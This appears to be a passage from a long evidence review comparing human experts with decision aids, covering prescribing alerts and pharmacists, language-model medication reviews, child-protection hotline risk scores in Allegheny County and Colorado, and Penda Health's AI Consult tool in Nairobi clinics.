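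A high override rate would be harmless if the overrides were right. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share that experts judged appropriate ran from 29% to 100%, and it varied by type of alert:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 14–57% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

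Differences in doctors' skill can't fully explain why the share of drug-interaction overrides judged justified ranged from 0% to 95%. Each research team wrote its own criteria for a justified override, and although reviewers within a team agreed closely, different teams might not have.

Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, examined 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units and tracked what happened to the patients. They judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential injuries followed 2.74 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were less than a fifth of the total but, at these rates, led to more than half of the actual or potential injuries.

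An accuracy of 81.6% would easily pass the test for overrides if both kinds of error were equally bad, but here they aren't. If wrongly dismissing an alert is more than about 4.4 times as bad as wrongly obeying one, these doctors would have done better to obey every alert. Wong and colleagues preferred to improve the alerts by suppressing those that doctors rightly ignore.

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to dismiss. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where rule-based software flagged 123,914 out of about 2.56 million. When the software displayed only a reminder, 1% of the flagged prescriptions were never issued. The figure was 54% when doctors had to either revise the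 prescription or give a reason, and 97% when they had to revise it. Mandatory revision makes doctors comply even when the rule is wrong, so it suits only rules with almost no exceptions.

### Errors that the software introduced

Ordering software also caused errors that paper orders had not. In 2005 the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues described many of them from the experience of doctors at a large teaching hospital. *Role of Clinical Pharmacists in Intensive Care Units* lists fragmented displays, double doses and incompatible orders among the main problems. A doctor who has to open several screens to see all of a patient's drugs can easily miss one. If stopping the old dose and starting the new one are separate steps, a doctor who forgets the first leaves the patient on both. Koppel's team showed how such errors arise but did not measure whether they outnumbered the errors the software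 prevented.

In the same year, Yong Han and colleagues reported that deaths rose among children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital after it installed a commercial ordering system. Staff could no longer prepare orders before a child arrived, and typing took longer than writing by hand, which matters when a child needs a drug within minutes. Critics replied that the hospital had changed other procedures at the same time and that the researchers had followed patients for only a few months afterwards. Doctors at a children's hospital in Seattle then reported that deaths did not rise after they installed the same software.

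Unlike Leape's, Han's comparison had no control unit, so it can't separate the software's effect from that of everything else that changed in those months. The Seattle result makes it unlikely that the program was dangerous at every hospital that used it. The Pittsburgh rollout may still have caused deaths, since two hospitals can fit the same program into their work in very different ways.

### Language models that check prescriptions

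The old alerts use only a drug's name and perhaps a test result. A language model can process the whole record, so in principle it can take into account that a patient has tolerated a combination for years. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave 27 hospital pharmacists a two-hour closed-book test of 100 questions, and the leading models matched or beat them on some of the tasks. However, the questions came from textbooks, and pharmacists at work can look things up.

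Medication reviews are harder with real patient records. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England, many of them chosen for their complexity. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom an expert clinician found a problem, and correctly found no problem in 59 of the other 71. But it identified all the problems and the right remedy for only 46.9% of patients.

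Only 14% of the model's failures were factual, such as mistaking a heart drug for an opioid. The rest came from applying sound knowledge badly. A frail 80-year-old woman had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. In another case, it recommended stopping a 1.25 mg tablet as a duplicate of a 2.5 mg one, though the doctor had prescribed both to make up a 3.75 mg dose. The researchers had told the model in its instructions that doctors often combine tablets this way.

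Part of the gap came from the data, because the records contained no free-text notes and the model could not ask for more information. The model was also modest even for 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. But the clinician saw the model's answers while judging them, which probably inflated the rate of agreement. In 92% of the failures, following the faulty advice without checking it would probably have caused mild harm or none.

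Two studies compared pharmacists working alone, a language model working alone and the two together. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 40 fictional cases containing 91 prescribing errors, based on errors reported at the researchers' Singapore hospital. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others without it. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 213 real outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, 62 of them faulty. The model was a small one that ran on the hospital's own server and received the official leaflet for each drug. Two junior pharmacists checked the prescriptions, and each prescription went to one of them with the model's advice and to the other without it.

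| Measure | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong: all errors, correctly handled | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Ong: errors that could do serious harm | about 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Ong: dosing errors | 52% | – | 43% |
| Liu: all prescriptions, correctly judged | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Liu: faulty prescriptions caught | 55% | 100% | 98% |
| Liu: sound prescriptions passed | 94% | 90% | 97% |

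Both studies suggest that pharmacists and automated tools complement each other, but Ong's evidence is weak. The study had only six pharmacists, and the overall differences between the three arrangements could easily be due to chance. The pharmacists also did worse on dosing errors with the model than without it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's general training didn't match local dosing guidelines, and they compare the result with radiologists who were misled by wrong AI predictions. If the model misled the pharmacists in the same way, they showed automation bias on a kind of error they handle every day.

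Liu's result is firmer, and one can trace the gain exactly. The model alone judged 198 prescriptions correctly. It caught every faulty one but also flagged 15 sound ones. The pharmacists overrode 11 of its alerts, 10 correctly and one wrongly, which raised the total to 207. Working alone, they had missed 28 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, but they were good at recognising a false alarm when the model named a particular drug and quoted the leaflet. Although they were less accurate than the model on their own, they still improved on its results, because checking a flagged item is easier than searching for errors.

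The test was narrow, though. The sample contained no dangerous interactions between drugs, and most of the faulty prescriptions were for a condition the drug wasn't meant to treat, which is easy to check in a drug leaflet. The system had no laboratory results, so neither the model nor the pharmacists' reference standard took much account of failing kidneys. Both pharmacists had only a year or two of experience, so a senior colleague might gain less. False alarms would also be more of a burden where fewer prescriptions are faulty. In this sample 29% of prescriptions were faulty and about 80% of the model's alerts were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% were faulty, about 35% of its alerts would be correct. Pharmacists might then start to dismiss them, as doctors do.

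### What it costs to have a pharmacist there

Harvard University (2000) quoted Leape as calling pharmacists "the most underutilized resource at the hospital". His team estimated that the pharmacist on rounds prevented 58 injuries in the unit in 1995. At $4,685 per preventable injury, that is a saving of about $270,000 a year, the figure *Outcomes-Pharmacist interventions reduce drug errors by 66%* (1999) reported to hospital managers. The hospital did not hire anyone new, because the pharmacist spent the morning on the unit instead of correcting orders in the pharmacy afterwards. A hospital without a pharmacist to move would have to pay for one. One pharmacist also can't join every round on wards where several doctors make their rounds at different times.

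Software isn't cheap either. The US government put tens of billions of dollars into electronic health records, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, though that money paid for far more than alerts. But software can check each additional prescription at almost no extra cost.

The pharmacists in Liu's study took 2.33 minutes per prescription alone and 1.12 minutes with the model. At the first speed, checking all 2.56 million prescriptions at Tang's hospital would take roughly 99,000 hours a year, or 55 pharmacists working 1,800 hours each. With the model, it would take about 27 pharmacists. Three would be enough to check just the prescriptions that the hospital's existing rules flag, but they would not see errors that no rule covers.

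Pharmacists at that hospital reviewed 1,384 prescriptions, about 1% of those flagged. The software sent them a case only when a doctor had given a reason for keeping the prescription and a pharmacist was online. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. Pharmacists rejected 220 prescriptions, and doctors overruled 60 of those rejections. Their role was very different from that of the Boston pharmacist, who stood at the bedside, because they had little time and couldn't see the patient.

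The same pharmacists had far more effect when they worked on the software's rules. In April 2024 they revised its dosing limits for mometasone, a steroid nasal spray, in children aged 3 to 11. Until then the software had flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of the spray. In May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew or changed about 15,000 prescriptions for the spray after an alert, compared with 243 of all the prescriptions that a pharmacist reviewed in person. Many of the corrections after alerts may have been minor, and Tang and colleagues did not count injuries.

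## Risk scores and call screeners at child-protection hotlines

In the prescribing studies, pharmacists and software mostly checked the same order. At a child-protection hotline, the screener and the risk score draw on different information, so each could make up for what the other lacks. The screener knows what the caller has alleged, which the score does not include. The score summarizes years of official records that the screener has little time to read.

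### The decision and the score

When a teacher, police officer or neighbour calls to report that a child may be in danger in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a trained screener records the allegation, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor then decides. State law requires an investigation whenever an allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, so the screener and supervisor have discretion mainly over neglect. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) gives unsafe or unsanitary homes as examples of reports that are harder to gauge.

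*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) finds that the county investigated about 44% of these discretionary reports in the 2010s. Its screeners did not learn what investigators found or what happened to families who were not investigated. They therefore lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trustworthy intuition.

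Since August 2016 screeners have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that predicts whether a child will go into foster care within two years if the county investigates. It uses hundreds of items from county databases about everyone named in the report, including earlier child-protection reports, court and jail records and, in later versions, the child's birth record. Race is not an input. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again and used records of public assistance, but the builders removed both in 2018.

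The model scores each child's risk from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. Under the current rules, if that score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, a high-risk notice appears instead of a number, and only a supervisor can decline to investigate. If the score is low and all the children are older, a low-risk notice appears with a recommendation against a visit, but the screener can ignore it.

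The score does not take into account what the caller says. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors at work. One screener handled a report that scored 20, about a family with a long history of using public services. This was a real broken-leg case, because the child was already in juvenile custody and a home visit would have achieved nothing. Another screener complained that a family could get a high score when an anonymous caller repeated an allegation that the county had just investigated and found baseless.

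### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in live cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident to compare the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

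The screeners paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. Among children whose correct score put them in the highest-risk group, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the overall rate stayed near 45%. Screeners rejected 34% of all high-risk flags and 43% of those shown by mistake, which is only a modest ability to recognise a false alarm. Many of the false flags were probably for children whose correct scores were just below the high-risk cutoff, since most displayed scores were close to the correct ones.

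Call screeners were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Children who should have had the high-risk flag were about as likely to get a visit when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

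They could do this because the fault affected only the model's inputs, and screeners could still read the correct records in the county's database. This happened soon after the launch, and the screeners had learned to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is Klein's worry about losing expertise.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model should have displayed. The study therefore shows that screeners noticed facts the model had missed. It shows less about whether they judged the danger correctly, though there is some evidence that they did. In the 11-to-15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored children they visited, compared with 15% of the others. But investigators work from much the same family history as the screeners, and the selective-labels problem remains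 because some children were never visited.

### Screeners' discretion and racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They supposed that it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. Two days before the conference at which they presented the paper, the county sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, recalculated everything. Their corrected figures for discretionary reports are:

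| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In interviews, some workers said they deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they paid no attention to race but gave less weight to old records or heavy use of public services. Black families in the county tend to have more of both, so giving these factors less weight would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it.

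The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence that the screeners improved on the tool. The county designed the tool to advise people, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call the tool-alone policy purely theoretical. At the chosen cut-off, the county would also have investigated about 59% of these children under that policy, compared with 47% under the screeners' decisions, so the two differ in how many children are investigated as well as in who decides. In the original data, though, the tool alone produced a larger gap than the screeners did at every cut-off of 10 or higher that Cheng and colleagues tried.

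A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions are better. If one group of children is in more danger, for instance because of poverty, equal investigation rates would leave more of them unprotected. Judging the decisions requires knowing which were right, and the evidence on that is very fragile. The original paper counted 51.0% of the tool's decisions as accurate and 46.5% of the screeners'. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis shows which is more accurate.

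The measure was poor because it counted an investigation as correct if the child later went into foster care or someone soon reported the child again, and the decision to investigate affects the chance of both. It also didn't capture what screeners were trying to judge, such as whether there was food in the house that day.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared 79,725 discretionary reports from before and after the launch. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by about 3.3 points, and a related gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool. Other changes during the study period could also affect a before-and-after comparison. To guard against this for removals, the researchers used abuse reports, which the tool could not affect,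 as a control group.

Both their result and that of Cheng and colleagues can be true. The reduction was concentrated among high-scoring reports, where the tool makes investigation the default for everyone. A model that would widen the gap if it made the screening decisions alone may still make screeners more consistent when they use it as advice.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Unlike these studies, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured whether children were safer. The randomised trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

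The county's teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss reports received since the last meeting. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. The county's tool resembles Allegheny's, and some of the same people built both. It also predicts removal to foster care within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20, mainly from the household's past contact with child protection. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, it ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time. The workers could look up nearly all of its inputs themselves.

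Grimon and Mills randomly assigned each household to have its score shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported the family again. When a team looked up a family in the control group, the tool displayed no score and the discussion went on as usual. Where a score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases. Teams could ignore the score, and the investigators who later visited the family did not see it.

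Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after the first report. Injury-related hospital visits were 21% lower in the group with scores, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the control group. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, and chance would produce a gap at least that large just under 5% of the time. The share of all children in the worst 1% of that index was 1.5% in the control group and 0.6% in the group with scores.

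These results are encouraging but near the limit of what the trial could detect. Grimon and Mills had named the six kinds of visit in advance, and all six fell, but they had not named the index or the analysis of the worst 1% in advance. A simpler count of hospital visits fell by 13%, which is weaker evidence, and the trial detected no change in repeat reports or removals. The tool was temporarily out of order for some children in the score group, and they did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement.

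### How decisions improved without following the score

The teams did not investigate more families or visit high-scoring children more often than they would have without the score. The chance of a visit hardly varied with the score in either group. If the workers weren't following the score, it is hard to see how it could have protected anyone.

The teams did choose different children, though. Children they decided not to visit came to less harm when the score had been available, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. The difference was especially large among unvisited children who scored 20. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams didn't have the score, and only 0.1 above when they did. Among the children who were visited, investigators found injuries on about 11% in the score group and 6% in the control group.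 The teams visited as many high scorers as before, but seem to have picked the ones who needed a visit.

Grimon and Mills explain this by distinguishing a child's risk from how much another visit would help. Suppose one family scores 18 after years of reports, but an investigator visited last month and today's caller repeats an old complaint. Another family scores 9, and the caller says that a parent who had been sober has started drinking heavily again. Ranking by score would send the investigator to the first family, but a visit may help the second more. In the trial, the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year.

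On this account, the score helped by summarising the family's history, so the team could focus on what had changed. The discussion notes offer some support. Teams with a score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

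This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. The differences in wording were small, and Grimon and Mills chose the groups of words themselves. They also cannot rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to think about the family's past. To separate the two explanations, a trial would have to show some teams meaningless scores.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which are better evidence of how people talk about a score. Caseworkers disregarded middling scores and noticed very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool but expects its effects to be uneven and perhaps modest.

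The law ruled out testing the Colorado tool alone, because it requires visits for some low-scoring children and forbids them for some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the best that the tool could have done if it had chosen the riskiest 30% for visits. Their estimate favours the tool by assuming that the children it would have left out would have been no worse off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the score still did slightly better than this best case, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore much better evidence that the score helped the workers than that their judgment improved on it.

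The workers may matter more for fairness. Following the tool alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. Teams that saw the score also cut investigations of low-scoring Black children far more than those of other low-scoring children, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children. Earlier drafts reported strong evidence that the tool narrowed differences in harm between groups. Grimon and Mills later traced that finding to a software error, and the estimated reductions in those differences are now too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

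### The case against the scores

The main objection is that these tools measure danger by predicting what the agency itself will do. One Allegheny caseworker told Cheng and colleagues, "we're the only ones that can remove the children". Past contact with the agency raises a family's score, a higher score makes another visit more likely, and the visit adds to the record. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports that one of New York City's models counts earlier contact even when the agency found no abuse or neglect.

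Poorer families also leave more records. A parent who uses public mental-health services appears in a county database, while one who pays a private therapist doesn't. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* adds that scoring families individually draws attention away from the social conditions that bring poor families to the agency.

Allegheny County has replied that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. Hospital records, which child-protection agencies don't create, provide broader evidence. In Colorado, higher-scoring children in the control group later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment, so the score does contain information about harm. This doesn't show that the score is equally accurate for a poor family and a rich one with the same problems, since the rich family's problems may never enter the database.

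Families also have little chance to contest a score. Many families that the agency doesn't visit never learn that anyone reported them. Colorado's workers saw no explanation of why a score was high, and an agreement between the county and the model's builders keeps secret which of the possible inputs the model uses. Parents who don't know about a score can't object if it is based on someone else's arrest record.

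Agencies answer that a person makes the decision. New York's agency says its models only prioritise cases for staff to review. Allegheny doesn't show investigators the score, and Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* explains that the county commissioned outside evaluations of the tool. These are real safeguards, but they don't give the family a way to correct an error. Human control also doesn't make the score harmless, since Allegheny's high-risk flag clearly changed which families got a visit.

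### Where the tools are in use

Allegheny County still uses its tool, now in a third version. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter investigation critical of such tools, reported in July 2026 that a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities had been open since 2022 without public findings. Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022, soon after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's. The Colorado county made scores available for all reports when its trial ended. The tool had cost about $280,000 over two years, and maintenance cost $15,000 a year after that.

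Other tools have done badly. According to Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback rated more than 4,100 children in Illinois as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, yet failed to flag children whose deaths later made the news. Illinois ended the programme in 2017. The third part of *The Number That Knocks* describes a 2022 statewide evaluation that found no evidence that the tool reduced severe maltreatment. Los Angeles abandoned one model after a pilot produced 3,829 false alarms and 171 correct warnings, but adopted a different one permanently in late 2024.

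The US government is now funding more trials of predictive models in child welfare through a $6 million programme that allows their use in hotline screening. Applications for the first round closed in July 2026. Indiana has begun a three-year federal pilot worth $600,000, but Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that its algorithm will match children with foster families rather than screen calls.

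## Language-model advice for clinicians in Nairobi

Many primary-care clinics in Kenya have no specialist to consult, so they can't choose between a pharmacist and better software as a Boston hospital can. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Much of the work falls to clinical officers, who study for three years, spend a year as supervised interns and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Without a language model, a clinical officer who is unsure about a patient would usually have no second opinion.

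### How AI Consult works

Penda Health, a Nairobi social enterprise, runs 16 clinics that are open around the clock. Its roughly 100 clinical officers see more than 1,000 patients a day, from newborns with fevers to adults with high blood pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gradually built advice into its electronic records. In 2019 and 2020 it added rule-based reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. Because the reminders covered few conditions, Penda added a language model in 2024. It commented on a visit when the officer clicked a button, which officers often didn't do.

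The second version of this tool, AI Consult, was introduced in January 2025 and runs automatically. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record (the complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on, the software sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green is a tick that needs no response. Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can then leave the plan unchanged.

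Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda's staff also chose to give missing vital signs a red warning, because an officer can't choose tests sensibly without them. They relaxed the standard for the patient's history after early versions required more detail than the clinics could realistically record. Without such choices, the tool would soon have caused alert fatigue, as prescribing software has in hospitals.

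Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a case in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, which Njeri took for a cold. A yellow box then appeared with a message that his heart rate was high and that she should check his heart. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. The model had only the heart rate from the notes, so finding the murmur depended on Njeri examining him with a stethoscope.

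### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who didn't, across almost 40,000 visits. The model also ran on the second group's notes, but its responses were not displayed, so the researchers knew which warnings those officers would have received.

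A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in 57% without it and 49% with it.

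An obvious weakness of the ratings is that the doctors saw only the notes. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit and the others wrote 490, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also funded the study and selected the raters. Ratings by two newer OpenAI models showed a larger benefit than the doctors' ratings did, with about 20% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues accept that officers may partly have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

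Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and just under 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of the quality of care. Those who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicines they wanted.

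Staff reported one death in each group. In the group without the tool, the patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model produced several red warnings, but nobody could see them. In the group with the tool, the patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model recommended oxygen, but this was in the first month, when red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

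### Switching the tool on and coaching people to use it

In that first month, Penda gave the officers brief training but no further support. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so showing officers the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda's staff watched officers at work in every clinic and found that the advice often arrived too late because the system slowed down when many officers used it at once. Some officers also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. Engineers cut the average response time to less than three seconds.

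From March, Penda named a strong performer at each clinic as a champion, who showed colleagues how to use the tool and coached them weekly. Penda's clinical leaders told each officer how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who did well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reductions in errors changed too:

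| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment are too small to distinguish from no effect. If Penda had stopped after that month, it might reasonably have concluded that the tool didn't work.

The champions were, on a small scale, embedded experts who knew the tool, the clinic and its patients. Their share of the improvement is hard to tell because the software became faster and the instructions to the model improved within the same few weeks. A bigger problem is that Penda aimed the coaching at the officers who had the tool, so the main result compares officers who had both with officers who had neither. A third group, coached on their notes without any model, would have shown what the champions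 could achieve alone, but the study didn't include one.

Officers also seem to have learned from the warnings. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response to some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among those without it. Over ten weeks, at least, this is the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers fear from relying on AI.

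### A trial that counted treatment failures

Agweyu and colleagues' trial deserves more weight than the first study because it was designed to measure patient outcomes and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. However, two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported cases without knowing which officers had the tool.

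Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, which is the decrease WEMU reported. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the share of patients whose officer had the tool varied so much between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it; at another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw totals partly reflect which clinic patients attended. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

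The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A very large benefit is unlikely, but a small one could matter, since five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

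The family doctors also read 2,000 sets of notes, and those written with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, withholding unnecessary malaria drugs, starting treatment for high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

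Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and disregarded the rest. The panel considered their response justified in only 28% of cases. By contrast, intensive-care doctors who dismissed prescribing alerts were right about four times in five. An override rate that suits alerts based on crude rules can therefore be far too high for better-informed advice.

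Officers found it no easier to reject bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers still had to request the model's comments. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and officers followed it at least partly in 67 of them. The officers' own first drafts had raised safety concerns in 547 visits, and the model's advice led them to reduce the risk in 118. The researchers found no patient whom the bad advice had harmed. Some of the model's mistakes came from missing local context. It read "FGC", a Kenyan officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

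The trial added no incentives to follow the model's advice, so in that respect it was more like the first month of Penda's rollout than the coached period, and this may have weakened the result. The control group may also have performed better than usual, because the trial began four days after the first study ended and some of the group's officers had probably just been using the tool. Nobody has yet tested whether AI Consult with Penda's full coaching programme reduces treatment failures.

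The model cost four cents per patient, or about $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits, not counting software and staff time. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which would more than cover the model's fee. At that price, a clinic doesn't need much evidence of benefit to try the tool, provided the advice does little harm.

### Doctors who examined the same patients

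*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided the main weakness of rating notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the worker's plans from before and after the comments without being told which came first.

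After seeing the model's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them give better care. The doctors who had seen the patients mostly disagreed. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often, but they included more useless tests. The advice led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each came back positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative.

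Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 of these patients judged that the model's advice reduced the share of plans with an error by about 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same patients saw a drop of about four points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the plans were especially poor or had changed a lot, so the figures don't describe the average visit. But the gap between the two groups' ratings makes it harder to accept note-based ratings, including Penda's, as a measure of care.

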